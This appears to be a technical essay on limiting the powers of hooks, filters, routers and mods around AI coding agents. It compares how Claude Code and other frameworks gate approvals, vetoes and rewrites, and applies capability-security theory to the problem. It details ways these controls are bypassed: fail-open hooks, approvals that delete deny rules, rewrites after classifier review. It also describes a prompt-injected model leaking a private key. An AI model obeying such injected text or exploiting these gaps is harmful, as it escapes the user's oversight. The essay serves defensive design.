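# Least-Privilege Declarations for the Hooks, Filters and Routers Around an AI Agent's Model

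## The software around a model and the powers it holds

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that turns the model's text into actions. The model only produces text, so other programs send it the conversation so far, read its reply, open the files or run the commands specified in the reply, and send back the results. Engineers call these programs the agent's scaffolding or, more and more often, its harness. Some parts of the scaffolding can block the model's proposed action, approve it without asking anyone, change it before it runs, or hand the job to a different model. Developers increasingly require an agent's tools to come with a declaration of what they may access, but the parts of the scaffolding that control those tools mostly run with all the permissions of the program that loads them. Whether these parts should also have declarations, and whether anything should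 enforce them, is an open question in agent security.

Under the definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026), a harness must have some power over its model. The paper sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning and acting, an interface to tools, management of what the model gets to read, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. Much of an agent's performance also depends on its harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which the same model scored 2% inside one coding agent and 12% inside another.

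### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request through the scaffolding of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffolding first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder, and the user's sentence. The README's text is not in the context yet, so the model outputs a request for a shell command that prints the file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the request and the output to the context, and sends the whole text to the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another request.

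Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". Before the request runs, a permission layer compares it with a set of rules and allows it, refuses it, or refers it to a person. Many agents add a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files and network addresses a running command can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat permissions and the sandbox as separate because they can fail independently. A command inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the user's work if the permission rules allow it.

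A model in such a loop receives only what the scaffolding puts into its context. If a component alters the README's text before it reaches the model, the model plans its diagram from the altered text. Rereading the file may not reveal the change, because the second read may pass through the same component.

### Hooks, filters and routers

A hook is code that the scaffolding runs when a named event occurs. A common use is formatting. *Automate actions with hooks*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, includes a recipe that runs the formatting program Prettier after every file edit, so that whatever the model writes has the project's usual spacing and quotation marks. This hook runs just after the action in the agent's loop. The model doesn't call it, and nothing about it appears in the conversation when the formatting succeeds.

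A filter inspects something that passes along the loop and allows, changes or blocks it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a filter that checks shell commands after the model proposes them and before they run. Suppose the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. Because the call is for the shell and the command begins with `rm`, the scaffolding starts a small script and passes it the full command. The script finds the text `rm -rf` and prints a denial with a reason. The scaffolding then drops the call and shows the reason to the model, which can try something else. For `rm file.txt`, the script would print nothing, which neither approves nor blocks the call, and the call would go on to the ordinary permission check.

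This filter is also a hook, since an event triggers it. The terms overlap because "hook" describes when code runs and "filter" describes what it does to the traffic.

A router sits between the assembled context and the model. It decides which model, agent or provider receives a request, or relays the traffic to it. A simple one might send "summarise this log file" to a small, cheap model and "redesign the database" to a large one. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists such routing rules among the common parts of a harness. In a design like Codex's, where each request carries the conversation so far, a router that relays the traffic handles that conversation at every step.

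Tools work differently from all of these. The model picks a tool from the list in its context and writes the arguments, and the resulting call goes through the permission check. A hook skips all of these steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, describe how the scaffolding starts a hook's command itself, outside the model's decision path and with the privileges of the host machine. The model can still influence whether the event happens, since a model that edits no files never triggers the formatter, but it cannot decide whether the hook runs once the event has fired. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does not stop a harmful hook, because the model never receives the request. The permission prompt does not stop it either, because it covers only the calls that the model makes.

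*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools from hooks by their purpose. Tools extend what an agent can do in the world, while hooks are points where the scaffolding exerts control over the agent, and the agent need not be aware of them.

### Two kinds of power

The formatter has to write files, which is a resource power, the ability to access something outside the agent loop, such as files, the network, credentials or other processes. The shell-command filter needs no file access, but it can stop the agent from acting. This is a control-flow power, the ability to change what the loop does next. Control-flow powers come in eight forms.

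| Control-flow power | What it allows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Read what passes along the loop | A hook writes every change of settings to an audit log |
| Add context | Put extra text in front of the model | After the scaffolding condenses a long conversation, a script reminds the model which package manager the project uses |
| Rewrite | Change an action before it runs | A filter strips a customer's name from a web search |
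| Veto | Stop an action | A script blocks edits to the file that holds a project's passwords |
| Approve | Let an action run without asking a person | A hook accepts the agent's plan on the user's behalf |
| Substitute a result | Replace what a tool returned before the model reads it | A filter blanks out an access key in a file's contents |
| Redirect | Send the work to another model, agent or provider | A router passes a billing question to an agent that handles invoices |
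| Force another step | Keep the agent going when it would have stopped | A hook refuses to let the agent finish until the tests pass |

Halting the agent amounts to a veto on every later step, and sending a call to a person for confirmation is a weak veto. A veto also tends to carry some power to add text that the model reads. Claude Code, for example, shows the model the reason for a denial, so a component that is only allowed to block calls can still pass text to the model.

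Some of the eight powers are much more dangerous than others. A bad veto stops useful work, which is occasionally serious, but a bad approval removes a safeguard. Claude Code's rules reflect this difference. When several hooks disagree about a call, a denial overrides an approval, and a hook's approval can't override a rule in the settings that forbids the call. Combinations of powers need particular care. For example, a Claude Code hook can replace a command's arguments and approve the result in the same response. The model never proposed the command that then runs, and the user may get no chance to object.

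A hook with control-flow powers can do damage even if it has no resource powers. The hook that accepts a plan only has to print a few words. Anthropic warns that if the hook's trigger is too broad, it would approve every permission prompt, including those for file writes and shell commands. Even a perfect sandbox around the hook would not prevent the harm, because the agent takes the harmful actions with its own rights.

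Write access to files can also lead to control-flow powers. Claude Code normally picks up edits to its settings files automatically, so a formatter that can write to those files could in principle register a new hook and gain the power to approve. Limiting control-flow powers is therefore of little use unless something also protects the files that grant them.

### Least privilege, declarations and enforcement

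Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system should have only the rights its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote a classic statement of it in 1975. Under this rule, the formatter would receive only notice of the edit and access to the edited file.

The formatter needs only one file name, but in practice it has ambient authority, meaning rights that code has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted them for the job. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes coding agents as inheriting "ambient filesystem, credential, and network authority" once a user installs them, and the agents' hooks inherit it too. Anthropic warns that ordinary hooks, which run a shell command, have the full permissions of the user's account and can read, change or delete any file the account can reach. They also receive the location of the conversation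 transcript, which they can read, and nearly all of the parent program's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys.

A declaration is a machine-readable statement, usually in a manifest file, of the powers a component asks for. The formatter's declaration might request permission to observe file edits and write inside the project folder, but no network access. The shell-command filter's declaration might request the power to veto shell commands, but no access to files or the network. A hook's entry in Claude Code's settings already declares the event and the program to start, but it has no general place to list what the program may do after it starts.

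Enforcement means making an undeclared power unusable. Claude Code has some small examples. A hook that sends its data to a web address can insert environment variables into the request, but only those listed in the hook's entry; the scaffolding replaces any others with an empty string. When a user sets a hook to run in the background, the scaffolding ignores any decision the hook returns, because the action has already gone ahead. This second limit exists because of timing and has little to do with security, but it shows how one could limit a control-flow power. The scaffolding already reads the component's answer, so it can discard an "approve" from a component that declared only a veto. Security engineers use the term "attenuation" for passing on a power in a weaker form.

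This method assumes the component can only send answers. But Claude Code also lets plugins supply hooks as functions that run inside its own process, where they may be able to alter the scaffolding directly. Discarding some of a hook's answers would then do little to limit it. Restricting resource powers requires a barrier in any case, typically one that the operating system maintains around a separate process.

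Without enforcement, a declaration is only documentation, and the code runs exactly as it would without one. An honest author's component may exceed its declaration through a bug, and a dishonest author will understate the component's powers. Gertler and colleagues, who propose a standard written record of an agent's scaffolding, acknowledge this limit. They discuss a reported flaw in a coding agent with database access, where text from outside users travelled through the same channel as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority. A description of the scaffolding "would not prevent such failures", they write, though it would help later investigators by establishing which controls were in force at the time.

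### Three answers

Should the components around a model declare specific powers, and should the scaffolding hold them to it?

I think the word "scaffolding" covers too wide a range of software, from the core program to a formatter that somebody downloaded last week, for all of it to be trusted without limits. The argument for trusting it is that the user or the employer chose it, and something has to have the power to overrule the model. Restrictions can also stop a filter from doing its job, because it can't judge a command if it can't open the script the command is about to run.

 

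Joshi divides the software around the model into a trusted base and its extensions, which include hooks, with a trust boundary between them. The contents of extensions are treated only as data until the permission layer decides otherwise.

Another approach is to restrict components according to who supplied them. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run the hooks in its settings files until the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the project folder. When a script starts the session, no dialog appears and the program treats the folder as trusted. An administrator can also block nearly all hooks except the organisation's own. Such rules are easy to apply because nobody has to work out what a component does. But once a supplier is accepted, its formatter has the same access to the user's files as its security filter.

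The remaining answer limits each component to the powers it declares, whoever wrote it. A formatter would get the project folder and no network access, whether it came from the employer or a stranger, and a shell-command filter could veto commands but never approve them. This takes more work, because authors have to write the declarations and the scaffolding has to check them. It would also be pointless if authors requested every power just in case. It can be combined with a limit by supplier, which would then determine how much power an author may request for a given component.

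How much least-privilege declarations help depends on how components fail. A formatter that copies access keys to a stranger's server uses powers its job doesn't require, and an enforced declaration would stop it. A filter that searches for `rm -rf` but misses the equivalent `rm -r -f` fails while using only the power it needs, so no declaration would catch the failure.

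## What current agent frameworks let their components do

The framework that loads a component determines what the component can do. Claude Code is a good first example because Anthropic publishes detailed rules for its hooks, covering 33 events and what a hook may do at each.

### Registering a hook in Claude Code

A hook's entry in the settings has three parts. The event sets when the hook runs, such as just before a tool call. The matcher limits the hook to certain cases, usually calls to particular tools, and without one the hook runs every time the event occurs. The handler is what runs, which can be a shell command, a web address, a question to a Claude model, a tool on an outside server, or a subagent, which is a second agent that can read files for up to 50 turns before it returns yes or no. The outside servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting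 tools to agents.

If the hook is a filter, its entry also determines what it can catch, and mistakes are easy to overlook. The matcher `mcp__memory` matches no tools, although it looks as if it covers every tool on a server called "memory". A filter registered only for `Bash`, the usual shell, never runs on a Windows machine without Git Bash, because Claude Code uses PowerShell there. Even a correct filter on file reads misses files the user mentions with an @ sign. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, by default, inserts their contents into the prompt without a tool call. An optional `if` pattern can narrow a hook to particular commands, but Anthropic calls the pattern best-effort and recommends permission rules for hard limits.

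Hooks can come from a user's or project's settings, an organisation, or a plugin, which is an installable folder of extensions. They can also be defined in the header of a skill, a file of instructions for a particular job. When the user or the model invokes a skill, Claude Code registers the skill's hooks and normally keeps them for the rest of the session. The model can therefore cause a hook to load by invoking a skill, even though it can't call the hook itself.

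### The event determines the powers

Once a hook has run, the event determines which of its answers Claude Code accepts.

| Power | Where a Claude Code hook has it | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | All 33 events | The matcher, on events that support one |
| Add context | Start of a session, user prompts, before and after tool calls, and several others | 10,000 characters per text; the model gets a preview and a file path for anything longer |
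| Rewrite | A tool's arguments before it runs; the user's reply to an MCP server | No hook can replace the user's prompt |
| Veto | Tool calls, prompts, changes of model, changes of settings, and others | A hook can't block a change to the organisation's policy settings |
| Approve | Before a tool call, or when a permission prompt is about to appear | Rules that deny a call or require a prompt still apply |
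| Substitute a result | After a tool call | The tool has already run |
| Redirect | No direct way, though a hook can veto a requested change of model | A hook can rewrite the call that starts a subagent, and that call can name a model |
| Force another step | When the agent or a subagent is about to stop, and when a task is about to count as complete | An error about a missing file doesn't count as a refusal to stop |

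These grants are broader than the formatter needs. It only has to know that an edit has happened, so its author registers it for the event that follows a tool call. But a hook on that event can also replace the tool's result, add text for the model to read, or stop the agent. The author didn't ask for these powers and can't decline them. If an attacker later altered the formatter, Claude Code would let it use all of them.

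When an MCP server asks the user for information during a tool call, a hook can change the reply before the server receives it. The hook runs even when the user refuses, and Anthropic warns that a hook that always returns "accept" turns a refusal into an acceptance. A hook can also replace the model's words on the user's screen, while the transcript and the model keep the original. This power doesn't fit any of the eight forms because it acts on the user rather than the agent, but it could still affect what the agent does if the user relies on the altered text when approving an action.

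Hooks can also get around the list of accepted answers. A hook on any of four events, including the start of a session and a change of folder, receives the path of a file where it can save environment variables. Claude Code runs this file's contents as shell code before every later Bash command, so the hook can add its own code to each of those commands even though none of the four events lets it approve or block a tool call. For PowerShell, Claude Code never runs the file, and it copies the variables only if every line is blank, a comment or a plain assignment.

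### Conflicting verdicts and approvals

Hooks that match the same event run in parallel, so one hook can't use another's answer. If their verdicts on a tool call differ, Claude Code applies the strictest one. Denial is the strictest, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow". "Ask" sends the call to the user, and the prompt shows whether the request came from a settings file, a plugin or a skill. "Defer" works only in scripted sessions, where it pauses the call so that another program can collect an answer. If several hooks add text, the model receives all of it.

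This order makes it safe to add a hook that only denies, because it can't override another hook's denial. Adding a hook that approves is riskier, because its "allow" takes effect whenever the other hooks return no decision.

Even then, the approval can't override a deny rule in the settings or a rule that requires a prompt. If the hook has rewritten the arguments, Claude Code checks the rewritten version against both kinds of rule. A hook's approval also doesn't skip some other prompts, such as those for a tool that an MCP server has marked as needing a person.

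However, a hook may be able to change the rules themselves. When a permission prompt is about to appear, a hook can approve the request and attach updates that add rules, remove rules or switch the session to a more permissive mode. These updates can last for the session or be saved in the user's or project's settings files. Anthropic's description of the update that removes rules makes no exception for deny rules. As documented, then, a hook could approve a harmless request and delete the rule that would have stopped the next, harmful one. The updates cannot change the organisation's managed settings, and a hook can switch on the mode that skips permission checks only if the session started with that mode available.

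A declaration with a single "approve" entry would be too coarse, because accepting one call and changing the rules for all later calls are very different powers. A Claude Code hook can do both in the same response.

Rewriting causes a separate problem in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user sees fewer prompts. A hook may change a call after the classifier has reviewed it. Claude Code can refuse the changed call. If the model proposes exactly the changed version in its next response, the hook can still deny it or send it to the user, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so the version that runs is the one the classifier saw. Anthropic largely exempts ordinary command hooks from this check in interactive sessions, including when they change shell commands and file edits, which are among the calls where a silent change could do the most harm.

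### A veto without an approval

Claude Code has one clear case of attenuation, in which a hook's powers depend on how it is registered. The Monitor tool runs a shell command in the background and passes its output to the model line by line. Since version 2.1.314, a hook registered for `Bash` also runs on Monitor's commands. It can deny such a command or send it to the user, but its approvals and rewrites take effect only if its matcher includes Monitor. Anthropic applies the same rule in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, where a function registered for `Bash` can deny Monitor commands but not approve them.

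Suppose a team wrote two hooks before this change, one that blocks dangerous shell commands and one that approves harmless ones such as `tail`, which prints the end of a file. After the change, the first hook automatically covers background commands too, but the second doesn't start approving them, because they may run for hours and the team never considered them when writing it.

Claude Code already enforces something close to a declaration of control-flow power. A hook's matcher specifies which calls the hook may approve, and the scaffolding discards its approvals for any others. But this rule covers only one tool, Monitor. An author can't register a hook that can only veto Bash commands, and a hook that matches every tool also gets full powers over Monitor.

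### When a hook fails

Most Claude Code hooks fail open. If a script is missing, crashes, returns invalid output or runs past its time limit (ten minutes by default for most command hooks), the action normally goes ahead. A misspelled path is enough to disable a security filter, although the user does see an error notice. Unix programs usually signal failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code treats that code as a non-blocking error. To block an action, a hook has to exit with code 2 or print an explicit denial.

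Version 2.1.295 added an `onFailure` setting that, when set to `"block"`, stops the action if a hook crashes, times out, has a missing script or returns a malformed answer. The setting is available for hooks that run shell commands or call web addresses. By default, most hooks still let the action continue after a failure. Anthropic excludes hooks that run in the background and hooks that can keep an agent working. The second exclusion makes sense, because blocking when such a hook breaks would send the agent back to work on a fault it can't repair.

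The exceptions make the defaults hard to predict. An Agent SDK hook function that times out blocks the tool call, and a hook that times out while checking a model change blocks the change. On Windows without Git Bash, a failed command hook can also block the call, even without `onFailure` set. Installing Git for Windows may then make the same hook fail open. An author who wants a filter to fail closed should therefore set `onFailure` explicitly.

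`onFailure` only works if the framework can detect that something went wrong. *Claude Code now has mods, and my own machine has no doorman* (Vonk, 2026) describes a hook that runs four editorial checks whenever Claude Code writes a file. The hook's last line discards every error and exits with the success code. If the hook finds a made-up number in an article, it prints a warning, but Claude Code still records a successful run, so `onFailure` couldn't catch the problem.

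### Limits by source and by destination

Most of the other restrictions in Claude Code depend on where a hook comes from. An organisation can block all outside hooks except those from plugins it has forced on. A looser setting also allows hooks from other plugins, but not from users' own settings files. A user can switch off all hooks except the organisation's, but a project's settings can switch them back on, because project settings take precedence over the user's. To prevent this, the user has to switch hooks off on the command line.

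Anthropic's *Plugins reference* states that a subagent supplied by a plugin can't have its own hooks, MCP servers or permission mode, "for security reasons". The same plugin can still supply hooks in its main hooks file, and those hooks run inside subagents too. The rule stops a plugin's author from declaring hooks at the top of a subagent's description, but it doesn't limit what the author can do. Plugins can also include monitors, which are commands that run for the whole session. Anthropic trusts these as much as hooks and doesn't sandbox them.

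Two settings work differently, because they restrict what a hook can do regardless of who supplied it, even if that was the organisation itself. One lists the web addresses that hooks may contact, and the other lists the environment variables that hooks may put in the headers of those requests. These settings do limit which resources a hook can use, but only for hooks that call a web address. A hook that runs a shell command can start its own network program and send any data it has, including access keys from the environment variables it inherits. An optional setting removes some of these variables before the hook starts.

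### Mods

On October 1, 2026, Anthropic released a more powerful kind of hook called a mod. A mod is a plugin with a JavaScript or TypeScript file whose functions Claude Code calls when events happen, according to Anthropic's *Create a mod*. The uses listed in its *Customize Claude Code with mods in TypeScript* include rewriting prompts, blocking risky commands and replacing built-in features.

Each function receives the event, such as a proposed shell command, along with an object and a function. The object, written `$`, gives the mod access to files, the network, other programs, the model and the user interface. The function, called `next`, passes the event to the next mod and finally to Claude Code itself. For example, a mod can replace `npm` with `pnpm` (both install JavaScript packages) by changing the command, calling `next` with the changed command, waiting for the result, and adding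 a note to tell the model what ran. If a mod returns without calling `next`, its result replaces Claude Code's and the command never runs.

Claude Fast's *Claude Code Function Hooks* examined a pre-release build from September 2026, and some details may have changed since. In that build, mods ran in an environment where `$` was the only way to reach anything outside. Claude Code loaded a mod only if every use of `$` was a direct, named call, so a validation command could list the calls in the mod's code before it ran.

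With this approach, the program derives the declaration from the code, so the author doesn't write a list of powers that may be wrong or out of date. A formatter whose list included network requests would stand out immediately. But the list would name only kinds of calls. It could show that a mod writes files, but a reader would have to study the code to find out which ones. It also wouldn't show whether a mod that intercepts commands vetoes them or quietly rewrites them, because a mod does both by returning values or passing them to `next`.

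The build also let an administrator's mod enforce limits by removing parts of `$`, such as file access, for the mods loaded after it. These limits applied only to mods, so the model could still write files with its own tools. The administrator set the limits, and a mod's author played no part in requesting less access.

Individual users have less protection than organisations. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 ‘모드’, 훅이 못 하던 프롬프트·화면까지 개발자가 고친다…샌드박스는 없다*, reports that the released mods run without a sandbox, that users should install them only from sources they trust, and that companies can control them through `sec-default`. Vonk likewise found that the protective mod loads only for organisations. These findings are consistent with the account that mods can reach the outside only through `$`, because if `$` offers file access and lets a mod start programs, code confined to `$` can still do most of what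 the user can do.

Mods also handle conflicts differently from ordinary hooks. They are nested, so the first mod in the configured order receives an event first and its result last. Alice Poteat, the Anthropic engineer who proposed the design, said that a later mod can't inhibit an earlier one. But if a filter inspects a command and passes it on, a later mod may change the command before it reaches Claude Code. A filter therefore has to come last to check the command that will run. The pre-release design allowed for this by letting administrators put some mods first and others last.

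Nesting also slows the agent down. In a community member's tests, reported by Claude Fast, eight ordinary hooks that each did 300 milliseconds of work delayed a file read by 640 milliseconds in total, because they ran in parallel. Eight equivalent mods took 2,427 milliseconds. These figures come from one machine and an unreleased build, but any design that passes an event through filters in turn will have the same problem. Mods that only passed the event along added little delay, about 5 milliseconds for 25 of them.

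Two other features of that build would matter for security if the release kept them. Claude Code skipped any mod that crashed or took too long, so mods failed open too. A mod could also call an MCP tool with Claude Code's own credentials and no permission prompt, bypassing the approval that the model needs.

### Other frameworks

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, requires little information to register a hook. Each hook consists of a Python file and a short `HOOK.yaml` file that gives the hook's name and the events it listens for. According to Nous Research's *Event Hooks*, the Python code runs inside the gateway, the program that loads it, with the gateway's credentials and tools. It runs without a sandbox or a first-run prompt, and safe mode doesn't skip it. Nous Research argues that anyone who can write to the user's Hermes folder can already run code as that user by other means. This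 argument is sound for outside attackers, but it doesn't cover a buggy hook that the user installed willingly or a later update that adds something harmful.

Letta goes further and recommends that users ask the agent to write its own scaffolding, in the form of mods. Letta's *Mods* describes these as fully trusted code that runs inside the Letta Code process. They can add tools, commands, event hooks, permission policies and adapters for model providers, so a single mod can control both what the agent is allowed to do and which company receives its requests. Trusting scaffolding assumes that a person chose it to keep the model in check, and that assumption is weaker when the model writes it. If the model wrote the permission policy, someone else needs to limit what that policy can allow.

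Four widely used agent toolkits place components in the loop through ordinary program code. In their late 2025 releases, what a component could do in each place varied considerably.

OpenAI's Agents SDK let its components do the least. A guardrail on the user's input or on the final answer could inspect the text and raise an alarm, which stopped the run. It could not override another check by approving the text. By default, an input guardrail ran alongside the agent, so the agent might already have called a tool before the alarm stopped it. A framework can restrict a filter to a veto by accepting no other answer from it, but the veto prevents a tool call only if it arrives before the call.

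In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a callback could run before a tool call. If it returned nothing, the call went ahead. If it returned a result, the framework skipped the tool and gave that result to the model. Blocking a call and making up its result were therefore the same operation, so a framework built this way would have difficulty letting a callback do one without the other. Middleware in Microsoft's Agent Framework wrapped each call, much as Claude Code's mods do, and could change the arguments, skip the call or replace the result.

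LangChain, a popular library for building agents, came closest to having components declare how they could change an agent's control flow. Its middleware could return a value called `jump_to`, which sent the agent to the end of the run, back to the model or on to the tools. The middleware's author listed the possible destinations in an option called `can_jump_to`, and LangChain used the list to lay out the agent's possible paths before the run started. A program could therefore read `can_jump_to=["end"]` and determine that the component might halt the agent but wasn't intended to force another step.

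This option exists so that LangChain can connect the agent's steps correctly. Treating it as a security boundary would be a mistake, because the middleware is ordinary Python running in the agent's own process, with all of that process's access. How LangChain handles an undeclared jump depends on how a given release connects those steps. Only a test of that release, with the middleware in each possible position, would show whether LangChain reliably refuses the jump. The option does show that developers will list control-flow powers when the framework needs the list to work.

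| Framework | Control-flow powers | How a component registers | Limits on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code hooks | Seven of the eight directly; redirect only by rewriting a call | Event, matcher and handler | The event determines which answers count; deny rules override approvals |
| Claude Code mods (pre-release build) | Observe, add context, rewrite, veto, substitute a result; can also submit prompts and start other agents | Functions attached to events in a plugin's code | Only direct calls through `$`; an administrator can remove parts of `$` |
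| Hermes event hooks | Observe the listed events, with the gateway's own access to tools and credentials | Event names in `HOOK.yaml` | No sandbox |
| Letta mods | Set permission policies, add event hooks and connect model providers | Local code that takes effect on reload | None intended; Letta treats mods as fully trusted |
| OpenAI Agents SDK guardrails (late 2025) | Observe and veto, for checks on input and final output | Attached to the agent in code | The framework accepts only an alarm |
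| Google ADK callbacks (late 2025) | Observe, add context, rewrite, veto, substitute a result | Attached to a point in the loop | A returned result replaces the step |
| Microsoft Agent Framework middleware (late 2025) | Observe, add context, rewrite, veto, substitute a result | Attached to a type of call | Same process as the agent |
| LangChain middleware (late 2025) | The same, and also redirect to another model and force another step | Attached to a point in the loop, with `can_jump_to` for jumps | The list shapes the agent's paths; same process as the agent |

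### What a component doesn't have to declare

Claude Code users learn little about what a plugin can do before they install it. A plugin's manifest gives its name and can add a version, a description and other metadata. Anthropic also shows an estimate of how much of the model's context each plugin in its official marketplace will use. A user can therefore compare the context use of two formatters before choosing one, but has to read the code to find out whether either sends data over the network.

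An ordinary hook's entry has no field for listing what its program may do, including which answers it may give. A hook that logs shell commands and a hook that approves them can have identical entries, each with the event before a tool call, the matcher `Bash` and the path of a script. Only the script's contents differ, and they can change after the user has reviewed the entry.

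## What security theory says about limiting an interceptor

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied how to limit what code can do, first for programs that shared one computer and later for code that interrupts other code. They found several ways to restrict a program to a small set of powers, but also that a program can often do more with a power than the power's name suggests.

### Principles from 1975

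In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information, including least privilege. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, since fewer programs could be responsible. If only 2 of a team's 30 hooks can approve tool calls, someone tracing a hook's bad approval has only 2 scripts to read.

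Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a mistake in a rule that grants access usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets something through, and nobody may notice. A filter that vetoes is a rule that forbids access. If it has the faulty matcher `mcp__memory`, it never blocks anything, so nobody complains and its author can believe for months that it works.

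The same principle applies to a component's own powers. A framework that follows it would accept from a hook only the answers somebody had allowed it to give. Claude Code instead gives a hook every power that comes with its event.

Complete mediation is the principle that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the facts may have changed since. This mistake is easy to make with agents. If a person approves a command and a hook then changes it, the person has not approved the command that runs. Similarly, a user who read a hook's script in May has not checked the updated script they run in June.

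### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a shared compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file named STAT in the system directory SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.

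The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and rejects them:

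- The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access there.
- A check for the name BILL would have missed the other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update it whenever a new one appeared.

The engineers then added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own rights or the user's. Some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

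Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held rights from both the user who ran it and its licence, and had no way to keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but it became dangerous when someone later gave the compiler the licence.

A filter around an agent can end up in the same position. Suppose a filter opens every script that the model proposes to run, and quotes the first suspicious line when it denies a call. The agent's rules forbid the model to read the user's private key. Following instructions hidden in a web page, the model proposes to run the key file as a script. The filter opens the file with the user's rights, finds a line that isn't a valid command, and quotes it in the denial. Part of the key is now in the model's context. A declaration that allowed the filter to read files and veto commands would have permitted every step.

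### Capabilities and manifest entries

Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had proposed a capability-based system in 1966. With capabilities, the compiler would have used tickets instead of file names. Tymshare's engineers would have given it a ticket for STAT, and each user would have supplied one for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL could not have supplied a ticket for it.

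*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) shows the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and hands them to `cat` already open. On ordinary systems `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but it could do this job without them. Similarly, if the scaffolding sent a formatter the text of the edited file and wrote back the result, the formatter would need no access to the project folder.

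A manifest entry such as "may veto shell commands" is text and gives the component no power on its own. Another program has to read it, decide whether to accept it, and then check the component's actions against that decision. A capability, by contrast, is a reference that the running code holds and uses to exercise a power. Without that reference, the code has no way to try to use the power.

Manifests and capabilities can work together. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a loader starts a program from its code and a list of references, which are everything the program can reach at first. An agent's scaffolding could read a manifest, show it to the user, and build the list from the entries the user accepts. Hardy warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got the disadvantages of both. A hook would have this problem if it received a short list of references but kept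 the user's full access to files.

The following pseudo-code shows a filter that receives the whole agent.

```
function check(agent):
    if "rm -rf" in agent.next_call.command:
        agent.cancel(agent.next_call)

    # the same reference also allows this:
    agent.permissions.allow_everything()
    agent.messages.add("Upload the log files first.")
```

The next filter does the same job with a copy of the command and a single function.

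```
function check(command_text, veto):
    if "rm -rf" in command_text:
        veto()
```

The scaffolding creates the `veto` function just before it runs the filter. The function only marks the current call as denied. The filter can't use it to approve anything, change the command or write to the conversation.

This is attenuation, since the scaffolding can do all of these things and passes on the ability to do only one. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), which presents a programming language and a desktop system based on capabilities, also describes a caretaker, a wrapper that passes requests along until its creator switches it off. An agent's scaffolding could switch `veto` off as soon as the check ends, so that the filter can't keep the function and use it on a later call.

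This design still has a weakness, because the command goes ahead if the filter crashes before calling `veto()`. The scaffolding could instead give the filter a function called `release` and hold the command until the filter calls it. The filter would then fail closed, since a crash would leave the command on hold. It would still have no power to approve commands, because releasing one would only send it to the ordinary permission check.

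All of this assumes that the filter has no other way to reach the agent. Miller and Shapiro exclude Java from their model because its objects can affect one another through shared variables, and C++ because a program can turn a number into a pointer to memory. Python and JavaScript callbacks can usually bypass the limits in similar ways, and many can load a library that opens files. A function like `veto` that runs inside the agent's own process therefore protects against an author's carelessness but not against a hostile author. Containing a hostile component requires a separate process with few rights, or a language that removes the other routes.

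### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. They add that nobody knows whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for the least permission or the least authority, and that the two are enormously different.

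A program's permissions are easy to list, but working out its authority requires knowing how the programs around it behave. Assuming that each of them will do anything it has permission to do gives a safe limit, but often an alarmingly broad one. Knowing how an intermediate program behaves can give a tighter limit. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these ideas formally for a small programming language.

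In an agent, the model has Alice's role. A component with permission to add a sentence to the context has authority over whatever the model does after reading it. The tighter kind of limit works well for `veto`, which is a few lines long and easy to check, but not for a language model, because nobody can prove how a model will respond to every sentence. A careful designer therefore uses the cautious method and assumes that the model may do anything the agent's rules allow.

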